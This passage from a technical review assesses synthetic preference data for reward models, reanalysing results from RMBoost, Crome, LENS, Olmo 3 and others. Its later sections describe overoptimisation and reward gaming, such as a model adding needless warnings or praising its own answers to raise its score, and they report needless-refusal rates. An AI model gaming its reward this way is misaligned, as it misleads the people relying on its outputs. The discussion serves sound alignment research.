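Even the best models did poorly, choosing the wrong response about half the time. A small single-score model did as well as a general language model almost 30 times its size, and its rankings were much more stable. Stability alone proves little, though, since a model that ignored the prompt would get 100%. Models that score each response alone may have low accuracy partly because ties count as errors.

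RMGAP covers only style, such as formality, length and technical detail. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, and the safety questions are all harmless. The benchmark therefore can't show how well a reward model would follow an instruction to put safety before helpfulness. But it suggests that adding a criterion to the input of an ordinary reward model won't be enough without training pairs in which the criterion changes which response is better.

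### Mix synthetic and human-labelled pairs

In all four designs, developers can combine edited pairs with human-labelled ones. RMBoost's mixes were at most half synthetic, and its pilot with seven synthetic pairs for every existing one did worse. At that ratio, 87.5% of the pairs come from one editing process, so any recurring pattern in the editing model's output strongly influences the reward model.

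In another pilot, Shen and colleagues trained on synthetic question-answering pairs alone, using about three times as many as the existing pairs, and saw some improvement. They left the result out of their main comparison because it depended on filtering rules they had devised by hand. The quality of the pairs may therefore matter more than the ratio of synthetic to existing pairs, and two pilots on one dataset can't establish the best ratio. Equal numbers of each are a sensible starting point, and the developer can compare a few other ratios on human-labelled pairs kept out of training.

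A developer with too many synthetic pairs can give them less weight instead of discarding some. If there are seven synthetic pairs for every human-labelled pair, multiplying the loss on each synthetic pair by 1/7 gives the two sources equal total weight. If the model gives a score for each aspect, the developer should check the ratio for each one, because an aspect such as safety could have no human labels even when the overall mix is even.

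Human-labelled pairs often have only an overall label, so they can't train the separate outputs directly. They can train the weights that combine them:

loss = −log sigmoid(sum over aspects k of w_k × [r_k(better) − r_k(worse)])

It is safer to freeze the aspect scores during this step, as one version of the *Pragma-VL* reward model does. Otherwise the safety output could start to reward length because length helps predict the overall label. Weights fitted this way also reflect the annotators' priorities. A developer who has already chosen weights or a minimum can instead use these pairs as a test, and read those where the model's ranking differs from the annotators'.

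## How much reward-model accuracy improves

Shen and colleagues tested RMBoost by adding its pairs to existing preference data and measuring how often the resulting reward model picked the preferred response. Accuracy rose in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. A typical gain is probably smaller, because one comparison with an unusually weak starting point accounts for almost a third of the total gain. Most of the figures also seem to come from only a few hundred test pairs.

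### RMBoost's main experiment

Shen and colleagues trained four small models on each of three tasks: question answering (14,982 existing training pairs), chat (33,897) and summarisation (92,534). They first taught each model to imitate good example answers, then trained it as a reward model. PaLM 2-L, a large Google model from 2023, generated the synthetic data for RMBoost and for three alternatives: AI labelling, West-of-N (which pairs the best and worst responses from a pool) and RLCD (which uses contrasting prompts).

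These are the pairwise accuracies, in percent, after adding each kind of synthetic pair to the existing ones:

| Reward model | Task | Existing pairs only | + AI labelling | + West-of-N | + RLCD | + RMBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Nano-1 | Question answering | 63.67 | 61.33 | 60.94 | 64.06 | 67.97 |
| | Chat | 79.69 | 76.17 | 88.28 | 88.67 | 90.23 |
| | Summarisation | 74.61 | 73.83 | 75.00 | 76.56 | 77.34 |
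| Gemini-Nano-2 | Question answering | 67.58 | 65.23 | 65.63 | 66.80 | 68.36 |
| | Chat | 92.97 | 89.06 | 90.63 | 93.75 | 94.14 |
| | Summarisation | 80.47 | 79.69 | 80.08 | 81.26 | 82.81 |
| PaLM 2-XXS | Question answering | 70.31 | 64.06 | 67.17 | 70.31 | 75.00 |
| | Chat | 90.63 | 89.56 | 92.97 | 93.75 | 93.75 |
| | Summarisation | 71.48 | 70.31 | 71.09 | 72.27 | 72.66 |
| Gemma 2B | Question answering | 60.05 | 56.64 | 57.03 | 60.55 | 61.47 |
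| | Chat | 86.28 | 82.81 | 85.94 | 87.50 | 87.88 |
| | Summarisation | 70.69 | 67.67 | 70.70 | 71.48 | 71.53 |

RMBoost improved reward-model accuracy by 0.8 to 10.5 points. AI labelling lowered accuracy every time, by 0.8 to 6.3 points, so a larger training set does not by itself improve accuracy.

RLCD, the closest competitor, raised accuracy in ten of the 12 comparisons. Its average gain across all 12 was 1.5 points, about half of RMBoost's. RMBoost never scored below RLCD in these mixes, but its lead was 1.6 points or less in ten of them. The two larger leads, of 3.9 and 4.7 points, were both in question answering.

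West-of-N lowered accuracy in eight comparisons. In this experiment, it changed accuracy on summarisation by between −0.4 and +0.4 points, whereas Pace and colleagues, who invented the method, gained 1.6 points with it on Reddit summaries. West-of-N may therefore work better than this experiment shows.

RMBoost's benefit doesn't seem to depend on PaLM 2-L. When Shen and colleagues repeated the question-answering and summarisation tests on the two Gemini models with GPT-4 as the generator, accuracy rose by 1.2 to 3.9 points. With GPT-3.5, the change ranged from −0.4 to +3.1 points.

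### How precise the figures are

Shen and colleagues report 81 accuracies for the two Gemini models and PaLM 2-XXS, including those for synthetic pairs alone. Seventy-six of the 81 match a whole number of correct answers out of 256, while only about two would match by chance. I infer that they scored these models on 256 test pairs, as they seem to have done when they varied the steps of the method.

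An accuracy measured on 256 pairs has a standard error of 2 to 3 percentage points. RMBoost's nine gains with these models amount to 2, 3, 3, 6, 7, 8, 11, 12 and 27 more pairs judged correctly. Only the gain of 27 is clearly too large to be luck. The gain of 12 would be statistically significant only if the two reward models disagreed on no more than about 30 pairs.

Accuracy rose in all 12 comparisons, which is better evidence than any single gain. But the four reward models share the same synthetic data for each task, and probably the same test pairs, so the experiment is closer to three independent comparisons than to twelve. If the synthetic pairs were useless, the chance of three independent rises would be 1 in 8, compared with 1 in 4,096 for twelve.

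With Gemma 2B, 16 of the 18 accuracies for the three alternative methods could come from a test set of 256 pairs, but none of the nine accuracies for existing pairs and RMBoost could. Shen and colleagues may have scored existing pairs and RMBoost on a larger test set. In that case, RMBoost's gains over existing pairs (1.4, 1.6 and 0.8 points) are fairly precise, but its leads over RLCD are differences between results on different test sets.

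They also trained a larger model, Mistral-7B. Accuracy rose from 87.43% to 87.9% on chat and from 74.65% to 75.01% on summarisation, and they report both gains as statistically significant. A change of 0.36 points is less than one answer in 256, so the summarisation test must have had more than 256 pairs. If it used the full test set of 83,629 pairs, the gain would be about 300 more correct answers, which would be convincing. The chat gain would be about 20 more correct answers out of 4,239, which would be significant only if the two models gave different answers on about 100 pairs or fewer.

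The gains that seem to have been measured on the most test pairs are therefore also small, between 0.4 and 1.6 points. They may be small because Gemma and Mistral benefited less than Google's internal models, but a developer with an open model should still plan for a gain of that size.

### The 10.5-point gain

The largest gain was for Gemini-Nano-1 on chat. Trained on the existing pairs alone, it reached only 79.69% accuracy, while the other three small models reached 86% to 93%. Adding West-of-N pairs raised its accuracy by 8.6 points and adding RLCD pairs raised it by 9.0, so most of the gain isn't specific to RMBoost.

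One possible cause is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Shen and colleagues trained Gemini-Nano-1 at more than 30 times the rate they used for Gemini-Nano-2. A high rate can make training unstable, which may have hurt the run on existing pairs.

Without this comparison, the average changes are +2.2 points for RMBoost, +0.9 for RLCD, −1.1 for West-of-N and −2.6 for AI labelling. The order of the methods stays the same.

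### Whose preferences the tests measure

The ratings in UltraFeedback, the chat dataset, came from GPT-4, although Shen and colleagues describe their existing data as human-rated. Their chat test therefore measures how well a reward model predicts GPT-4's ratings. It also leaves out close calls, because they paired the highest- and lowest-rated of four responses and kept the pair only if the ratings differed by at least 1.5 points. That probably explains why several accuracies exceed 90%.

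On the tasks with human labels, RMBoost's average gain was 2.8 points for question answering and 1.8 for summarisation. Summarisation had about six times as many existing pairs, which fits the idea that synthetic pairs help most when other data is scarce, but two tasks are too few to establish this.

On chat, the existing pairs also have AI labels, and they produced better reward models than a mix that included PaLM 2-L's labels. PaLM 2-L may have been a weak judge, or it may have disagreed with GPT-4, so the poor result for AI labelling doesn't show that AI labels are harmful in general.

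### Training on synthetic pairs alone

Reward models trained only on RMBoost's synthetic pairs were less accurate than those trained on the existing pairs in all 12 comparisons, by 2.3 to 17.6 points. Shen and colleagues suggest that the existing training pairs resemble the test pairs more closely, since both come from the same dataset. The results support this explanation, because the average gap was about 12 points on chat, where GPT-4 had rated both the training and the test pairs, and about 5 points on each of the other tasks.

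RMBoost's advantage over RLCD is also weaker without the existing pairs. It was ahead in seven comparisons, tied in one and behind in four, with an average lead of 0.5 points. If better labels were the only advantage of edited pairs, the lead should be as large here as in the mixes. Edited pairs may mainly supply something the existing data lacks, such as close comparisons, or the larger lead in the mixes may be partly luck.

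### A test on maths tutoring

Petukhova and Kochmar tested similar pairs generated by a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, and measured accuracy against human verdicts. When people checked the intended labels, they accepted more than 90% of them. Three AI judges combined matched human verdicts on only 67% of a different set of pairs, which was probably harder.

Better labels did not reliably produce better reward models. Petukhova and Kochmar compared 2,979 pairs ranked by people's ratings of each response with 11,346 synthetic pairs, and then combined the two sets. These are the accuracies on 414 pairs with human verdicts:

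| Reward model | Rating-based pairs | Synthetic pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69% | 68% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 69% | 69% | 67% |

Adding all the synthetic pairs raised accuracy by 1 point for two models and lowered it by 2 points for the third, so the average change was zero. Accuracy rose by 2 to 4 points for every model on a second test, but that test's labels came from the same weighted ratings as the training pairs. A developer who used only the second test would have concluded that the synthetic pairs helped.

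The smallest model's accuracy rose from 68% to 74% only with one of two selected groups of synthetic pairs, the best of 14. Petukhova and Kochmar report p-values of 0.018 and 0.047 for these gains, using McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same pairs. Neither meets the threshold of about 0.004 that a standard correction for 14 attempts requires. The average across the 14 groups was 70%, so a group chosen at random would have added about 2 points on average.

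The p-values may also be too low because the test pairs aren't independent. The human verdicts cover 337 pairs from just 25 dialogues. Petukhova and Kochmar inferred the other 77, counting A as better than C when people preferred A to B and B to C. The annotators had also defined the aspects from their discussion of these comparisons, which gave the method an advantage on this test.

The best small model beat some much larger general reward models. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 64%, and RewardAnything, which received a written description of good tutoring, scored 68%. However, the small model reached 68% even without synthetic pairs, so data from the right domain seems to explain most of its advantage over the Skywork model.

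Averaging the scores of two reward models, one trained on rating-based pairs and the other on synthetic pairs, could be more accurate than training one model on both. Two such models with 0.5 billion parameters were about equally accurate, but only about 30% of their mistakes overlapped. If that means 30% of each model's mistakes, the overlap is about what chance would produce, since each model was wrong on 31% or 32% of pairs. Petukhova and Kochmar propose averaging the scores but have not tested it.

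### A large gain on some aspects and none on others

*RecRM-Bench* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger improvement. Its reward models are for an assistant on Meituan, a Chinese platform for food delivery and local services. One checks whether a response follows the assistant's instructions on six aspects.

Real responses contained too few examples of some failures, so the researchers generated more. They selected 2,000 responses that an AI judge considered perfect and had a language model rewrite them to break one kind of instruction while keeping the rest intact, which produced 6,422 flawed responses. Like RMBoost, the procedure decides the verdict before generating the response, but the reward model learns to write scores for single responses instead of comparing pairs.

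| Aspect | Without synthetic responses | With synthetic responses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All aspects (overall score) | 57.03% | 72.66% | +15.63 |
| Format | 60.94% | 71.88% | +10.94 |
| Role | 75.00% | 83.59% | +8.59 |
| Constraints | 83.59% | 88.28% | +4.69 |
| Process | 80.47% | 84.38% | +3.91 |
| Content quality | 66.41% | 67.19% | +0.78 |
| Style | 75.00% | 74.22% | −0.78 |

Every figure is a multiple of 1/128, so the test probably had 128 items. If so, the changes in content quality and style are one answer each, and the overall gain is 20 answers. A gain of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

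However, it may be weak evidence of how well the model judges ordinary responses. Synthetic responses make up 76% of the instruction-following database. If the test items came from the same database, a model trained on synthetic responses had already seen the same kind of edit, written by the same model. The starting point was also weak. The reward model trained without synthetic responses scored almost 8 points below LongCat-Flash-Chat, a general language model with no special training for the task, which scored 64.84%.

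The differences between aspects are more informative. A broken format or a response outside the assistant's role is easy to create and recognise. Content quality includes accuracy and depth, which are closer to what RMBoost tries to vary, but the synthetic responses made almost no difference on this aspect. An average over the six aspects would have hidden this problem. Zeng and colleagues conclude that subjective aspects need more sophisticated generation methods.

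### Change the embedding instead of the text

Writing new responses may not be necessary. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, create synthetic pairs from embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. Their method, LENS, works as follows:

1. A language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding of 4,096 numbers.
2. A small network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each embedding to 16 numbers and then reconstruct it. During training, it also pushes preferred and rejected responses apart.
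3. LENS adds a little random noise to the 16 numbers, keeps the most plausible results, and expands them into new embeddings.
4. A small reward model trains on pairs that combine original and new embeddings, with the original labels.

A new pair keeps the right label if the noise is small compared with the difference in quality. Tao and colleagues prove a bound of this form:

new gap in reward ≥ original gap − effect of the noise − reconstruction error

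The bound guarantees little for close pairs, whose original gap is small. If an annotator clicked the wrong button, LENS can't correct the label and makes more pairs with the same mistake.

The experiments started from 1,000 human-labelled pairs. Tao and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of 16 responses, then recorded the average score that a strong Skywork reward model gave to its choices. Higher scores are better, but they are not pairwise accuracies, so they can't be compared with RMBoost's results.

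| Training data | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs, whole language model trained | 1.49 | 0.69 |
| Eight times the data, with new text responses | 1.93 | 1.23 |
| Original pairs, small network on embeddings | 1.43 | 0.78 |
| Eight times the data, with LENS | 2.20 | 1.48 |

LENS did better than the text-based methods and generated its data in 0.2 hours instead of 3.6 hours. The text-based method in the table even had the advantage of a reward model trained on more than 100,000 pairs to choose its winners and losers. With other sources of labels, text-based data sometimes lowered scores. When Tao and colleagues took the preference from the language model's own probabilities for each response, the score on HH-RLHF fell from 1.49 to 1.32.

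None of the text-based methods in the experiment fixed the label first, so the results don't show whether LENS would beat RMBoost. The two also have different uses. LENS makes variations on the comparisons a dataset already contains, so a developer can't use it to request an answer to the warfarin question that omits the bleeding risk. Nobody can read a synthetic embedding to check whether its label is right, either. LENS suits a developer who wants to extend a set of a few hundred or a few thousand reliable pairs. Even with 100 original pairs, four times the data raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93.

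### Check the labels more carefully

*Skywork-Reward-V2* improves the labels on existing responses. The researchers gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. People checked a small share of them, language models labelled similar pairs using the human verdicts as examples, and reward models then filtered the rest. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the final 26 million pairs averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%.

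This result depended on more than the number of pairs. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the researchers' starting model. In a smaller experiment on the first round of checking, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and filtering them with human annotators raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labelled raised the score by 0.9 points over unaided AI labelling.

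This is further evidence against relying on AI judges alone, although the judges in question are now dated. But human labels weren't always much better. The researchers compared three ways of working, starting from a model that scored 71.0:

| What annotators had | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and the qualities wanted | 72.1 | +1.1 |
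| Also search engines, AI assistants and a detailed protocol | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The same annotators labelled a different set of pairs under each condition, and reward models trained on those sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. The 0.4-point gain from unaided human labels could therefore be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from telling annotators what to look for and giving them ways to check facts and code.

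The same should apply to edited pairs. A person with a search engine could confirm that an answer meant to be less accurate contains an error, using the record of the intended edit to find it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* did not test edited pairs, so how much this check would improve RMBoost is unknown.

The project also found that, among 31 open reward models, raising the RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently improve results on newer benchmarks. This is a reason for caution about Crome's gains, most of which were measured on RewardBench.

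### How to run a fairer test

A fair test would add the same number of pairs to the same starting data in several ways:

| Pairs added | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| None | The starting point |
| More human-labelled pairs | What ordinary data would have added |
| Two independent responses with AI labels | Whether editing beats judging |
| Pairs from contrasting prompts | Whether the model needs to see the first response |
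| Edited pairs with their intended labels | The effect of preference-conditioned generation |
| The same edited pairs with AI labels | Whether the benefit comes from the labels or the responses |

The last row matters because edited pairs differ from ordinary ones in both respects. Yang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for RLCD, but Shen and colleagues did not report one for RMBoost.

The same model should write all the synthetic responses, and every version should have the same number of pairs after filtering. Each version also needs its own learning-rate search with the same number of trials, because a poorly tuned baseline could produce another 10-point gain.

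Methods that use the same number of pairs can differ in cost. If a human label costs a dollar, the money needed to generate RMBoost's whole summarisation dataset with GPT-4 would buy only about 150 labels. A second comparison should therefore use the same budget for each method, including the cost of checking the pairs.

The test pairs should be ordinary, unedited responses from the language model that the reward model will score. Annotators who haven't seen the guideline should label them, with the responses in each pair shown in random order. One pair from each of many prompts is better than many pairs from a few, because mistakes tend to repeat across pairs that share a prompt.

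The number of test pairs needed depends on how small a gain the experiment should detect. If two reward models disagree on 15% of pairs, an experiment with 256 test pairs has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 7 points. Detecting a gain of 2 points, which is closer to RMBoost's typical result, takes about 3,000 pairs, and labeling each pair once would cost $3,000. Using several annotators per pair would cost more, but it would also show how often people agree, and therefore how much the reward models could still improve.

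Annotators should give a verdict on each aspect as well as an overall one. About 500 pairs that people judge to differ in safety would be enough to detect a 5-point change in safety accuracy. The results should also include accuracy on pairs where the preferred response is shorter, because a reward model that has learned to favour length will do badly there.

Finally, the experiment needs several runs with different random seeds. At least some runs should regenerate the synthetic pairs, because repeating only the training would not show whether one batch of edits happened to be unusually good.

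## Whether a better reward model yields a better-aligned language model

A reward model is useful only if it leads to better responses for people. Researchers test this by using the reward model to choose among several responses, by training a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, or by leaving out the reward model and training the language model directly on the preference pairs. The downstream tests of RMBoost and Crome only involve choosing among responses, which leaves the language model unchanged.

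### Choosing the best of several responses

Shen and colleagues had a language model write nine responses to each prompt, and each reward model picked the response it scored highest. A larger model, Gemini-Pro, generally preferred RMBoost's picks to those of the other methods. The paper's introduction refers to "the LLM trained with our RMBoost", but Shen and colleagues did not train a language model in this test.

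The choice of rater also limits what can be concluded from a win. The rater was Gemini-Pro, which Shen and colleagues had trained on each dataset's original preference pairs. Those pairs also made up at least half of each training mix in their main experiment. If the preferred responses in them tended to be longer, the reward model and the rater could both have learned to favour length, and the rater would count a longer pick as a better one. The result is therefore close to another measurement of accuracy, but it also shows that RMBoost's advantage held on ordinary responses from a language model that had written none of the synthetic pairs.

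Crome's test used an outside judge. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Gemma-2-9B wrote N responses to each of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, and GPT-4 compared Crome's pick with that of a plainly trained reward model:

| N | Crome wins | Plain model wins | Ties | Crome's share of decided comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
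| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

Crome's win rate rises with N only because there are fewer ties. It won about two-thirds of the decided comparisons at every N, and the results against RRM, the earlier augmentation method, were almost the same. Many ties probably occur because both reward models pick the same response, which happens often with four candidates and seldom with 32. Winning two-thirds is still a solid advantage, although GPT-4, the judge, may favor long or well-formatted answers. Crome also picked correct solutions to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, more often than both alternatives, and that result doesn't depend on a judge's preferences.

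The safety results are less reassuring. The researchers ran the same kind of selection on WildGuardTest, which mixes harmful and harmless prompts, and a classifier checked the chosen responses:

| N | Harmful replies: plain | Harmful replies: RRM | Harmful replies: Crome | Needless refusals: plain | Needless refusals: Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% | 6.3% | 7.0% |
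| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% | 5.8% | 6.0% |

Crome had the fewest harmful replies at each N, the number of responses the reward model chose from, and the researchers emphasise that its lead grows with N. But harmful replies became more common with N for all three reward models, and picking from 32 responses with Crome was less safe than picking from two with the plain model. Picking at random would keep the rate the same at every N, so the rise means that, on balance, the reward models scored harmful replies above safe ones.

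Crome's safety accuracy on RewardBench was 12 points higher than RRM's, but here using Crome instead of RRM lowered the rate of harmful replies by 2.3 points. The difference may be smaller here because a pool of 32 responses to a harmful request is more likely than a benchmark pair to contain a fluent, detailed, harmful answer.

Across many reward models, accuracy predicts how well selection works. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench. In most of its categories, a reward model has to find the one good response among four, so guessing gives 25%. They tested 113 reward models on it, then had each one pick the best of 16 responses on seven other tests covering maths, coding, general knowledge and chat. The correlation between the models' average scores on RewardBench 2 and their average scores on the seven tests was 0.87.

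That figure comes from a fairly weak model, an early version of Tülu 3 trained only to imitate example answers. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger language models, but too many of the 16 responses were already correct for the choice among them to matter much. Selection should therefore help a strong current model less on tasks like these.

### Training the language model against the reward model

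Early reinforcement-learning results suggested that imperfect labels are good enough. In Lee and colleagues' RLAIF experiments, the AI judge disagreed with people on more than a fifth of summary pairs. Yet people preferred summaries from a language model trained with AI labels over those from the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained with human labels. When people compared the two trained models directly, they had no preference.

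Yang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to test RLCD's prompt-based labels, which clearly beat AI labels only with the smaller model. Both studies are from 2023 and used models much weaker than today's.

Neither Shen and colleagues nor the Crome researchers trained a language model against their reward models. Mu and colleagues did run reinforcement learning, but they used responses written to a specified quality only to tune a correction to an existing reward model. Their result therefore provides little evidence about using a reward model trained on edited pairs.

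The best available guide is therefore how reward-model accuracy in general relates to the outcome of training. Malik and colleagues trained the early version of Tülu 3 with 17 different reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. These are seven of the 17 runs:

| Reward model started from | Preference pairs | RewardBench 2 accuracy | Language model's average after PPO |
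|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tülu | 72.9 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final version | Skywork and Tülu | 68.7 | 59.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B, early version | Skywork | 66.7 | 57.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B, early version | Tülu | 55.6 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, early version | Tülu | 49.8 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B, early version | Tülu, with flipped labels | 42.0 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B, early version | Tülu, with flipped labels | 6.1 | 38.0 |

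Very bad reward models harmed the language models trained with them, but above a certain level, more accuracy made no difference. Nine of the reward models came from the Tülu family and were trained on correctly labeled Tülu pairs. Their accuracy ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, yet the resulting language models all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. If 19 points of accuracy made no visible difference, the 2 or 3 points that RMBoost typically adds on its own tests could easily make none either.

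The most accurate reward model in the experiment barely improved the language model, Tülu 3, although it was the best of the 17 at picking from 16 responses. The reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as Tülu 3. The two differ only in their later training, but this was evidently enough to prevent a larger improvement. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

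This evidence has limits. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, which probably narrows the differences. The nine benchmarks also mostly test knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, so a reward model that judged honesty or safety better could have produced a better-aligned language model without changing the average score much.

### A preference for familiar text

Malik and colleagues also found that reward models favor responses from the model they were built on. They collected responses to 977 prompts from eight language models and had reward models rank them. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's responses higher than other reward models did, and the same was true for Qwen and Tülu. The effect was small but statistically significant. Training on Tülu's preference pairs also raised the ranking of Tülu's responses.

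This could help explain why the Llama-based reward models worked poorly for training Tülu, since some of their scores may have rewarded Tülu for sounding like Llama. Malik and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

The runs with Skywork pairs suggest a more direct risk of using synthetic data. In two runs, the reward model and the language model it trained started from the same model, but the reward model had seen only Skywork pairs. The language model scored 57.0 and 58.5, lower than in the runs with Tülu pairs. Malik and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar prompts. The responses may matter too, because the language model wrote some of the responses in Tülu's pairs. Edited pairs usually contain text from a stronger outside model, as RMBoost's did, so a developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should have the language model being trained write at least the first response in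 each pair.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach poorly

Accuracy measures whether a reward model ranks two responses correctly, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart their scores are. Malik and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues (2025), who found that the variance of a reward model's scores across a language model's responses to the same prompt affects how well training works.

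The reason is visible in what training tries to achieve. It usually maximises the average score minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. The ideal solution has a simple form:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

Suppose a language model is equally likely to write a good answer and a mediocre one, and β is 0.05, as in Malik and colleagues' main runs. If one reward model scores the good answer 0.1 higher, that answer's ideal probability rises from 50% to 88%. If another scores it only 0.01 higher, the probability rises to 55%. Both reward models rank the answers correctly, so they have the same accuracy and would make the same choice in best-of-N selection, but training with the second would change the language model very little.

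Lowering β doesn't fix small reward gaps when a reward model separates responses well on some prompts but gives nearly equal scores on others. A β small enough for the prompts with nearly equal scores would allow extreme changes on the rest. Lowering β would work if every gap were too small by the same factor.

I expect the kind of edit to matter here. A reward model trained on obviously damaged responses may learn to recognise damage and then give almost the same score to everything a competent language model writes. Pairs that differ in one modest respect should teach it to distinguish between ordinary responses. Before any reinforcement learning, developers can check this by scoring about 16 responses per prompt from their own language model to see how much the scores vary. They also need people to judge some of those responses, because random errors make the scores vary too.

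### Overoptimisation

Training a language model hard against a reward model can also make its responses worse while their scores keep rising, which is called overoptimisation. This happens because the reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those in its training pairs, and the language model gradually learns to write responses unlike them.

Suppose the edited pairs about warfarin teach a reward model to score an answer with a bleeding warning above one without, but no pair contains an answer with ten warnings. If the score happens to rise with each added warning, the language model will learn to keep adding them. The assistant that Sun and colleagues trained with SALMON developed similar habits, such as praising its own answers.

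Best-of-N selection limits the damage from reward model errors, because it can make any response at most N times as likely as before. If the language model writes a certain type of bad response once in 1,000 tries and the reward model greatly overrates it, picking the best of nine would produce it at most 0.9% of the time, and picking the best of 32 at most 3.2%. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. If the reward model scored these responses 0.5 higher than all others and β were 0.05, the ideal solution under the formula above would produce them 96% of the time.

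A reward model that does well at selecting responses, as RMBoost's does when picking the best of nine, may still fail in reinforcement learning, because the rare response that ruins training may never appear among nine samples.

A larger β keeps the language model closer to its starting point, but it prevents some real improvement. Developers can stop training when people's ratings fall, even if the reward model's scores are still rising. They can also collect high-scoring responses from the partly trained language model, have people judge them, and retrain the reward model on the results. Preference-conditioned generation could help with this retraining. Once someone notices the ten warnings, a developer can request pairs in which the response with a single clear warning is preferred.

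### Training directly on the pairs

DPO results show what language models learn from pairs whose label someone chose in advance, but not whether a better reward model would improve alignment, because DPO uses no separate reward model.

The largest example is *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers found that training the reasoning version to imitate more responses from Qwen3-32B made it worse. They instead paired each of those responses with one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about 50 times smaller, and always marked the larger model's response as better. They wanted the rejected responses to be as poor as possible to make the contrast clear. Training on these pairs improved the reasoning model on many benchmarks, but scores on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, fell slightly, from 77.9 to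 75.9 for the 7B model and from 83.7 to 82.3 for the 32B model.

The version for ordinary chat improved a lot as well:

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 74.4 | 86.6 |
| Reasoning (BigBench Hard) | 51.0 | 69.3 | 69.0 | 82.1 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 35.4 | 49.6 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 42.2 | 69.7 |
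| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 92.1 | 88.9 |

These gains can't be attributed to the large-and-small-model pairs alone. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the chat data also included 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 longer conversations, alongside 125,000 of the large-and-small-model pairs. Safety also fell by about 3 points in the larger model, a drop that an average over all the tests would hide.

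### Learning from the difference

Olmo 3's pairs are based on the delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues. They propose that a language model can learn from the difference between two responses even when both are worse than those it already writes.

In their experiment with bold section headings, training on pairs in which a three-section response was preferred to a two-section one made the model write far more sections. Training it to imitate the three-section responses instead lowered its average from 5.9 sections to 4.4. Imitation moved the model towards three sections, while the pairs taught it to add sections even though it already averaged more than three.

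Geng and colleagues found the same for general quality, using UltraFeedback pairs written by models weaker than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training Llama to imitate the preferred responses lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, but training it to favor the preferred response over the rejected one in each pair raised the average to 64.5.

They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Let each model's quality be its cosine similarity to a perfect model, where 1 is perfect. Take a student at 0.6, a better teacher at 0.3 and a worse teacher at 0.1. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's answers improves it, given enough dimensions and suitable training settings, if

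(0.3 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.6²) − 0.6 × overlap > 0

The overlap measures how much the difference between the teachers points towards the student's existing mistakes. Here the student improves as long as the overlap is below about 0.21. In a model with very many dimensions, unrelated mistakes hardly overlap, so most pairs of teachers would improve the student.

Geng et al.'s results fit this account fairly well. They made 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models, and performance rose with the average quality gap up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. He et al., by contrast, found that the widest gaps did the most harm. They sorted individual pairs by gap, whereas Geng et al. averaged over whole datasets, which may explain the disagreement. The two datasets that made Geng et al.'s model worse both paired the 72B model with another large model. Both responses in these pairs were much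 better than the trained model's own, and training made both less likely.

In another test, Geng and colleagues kept the responses and changed only the labels. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size-based labels, so the source of the labels made little difference with these responses. On OLMo 2, an earlier Olmo model, the size-based pairs reached 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the developers' original preference data, which relied on much stronger models.

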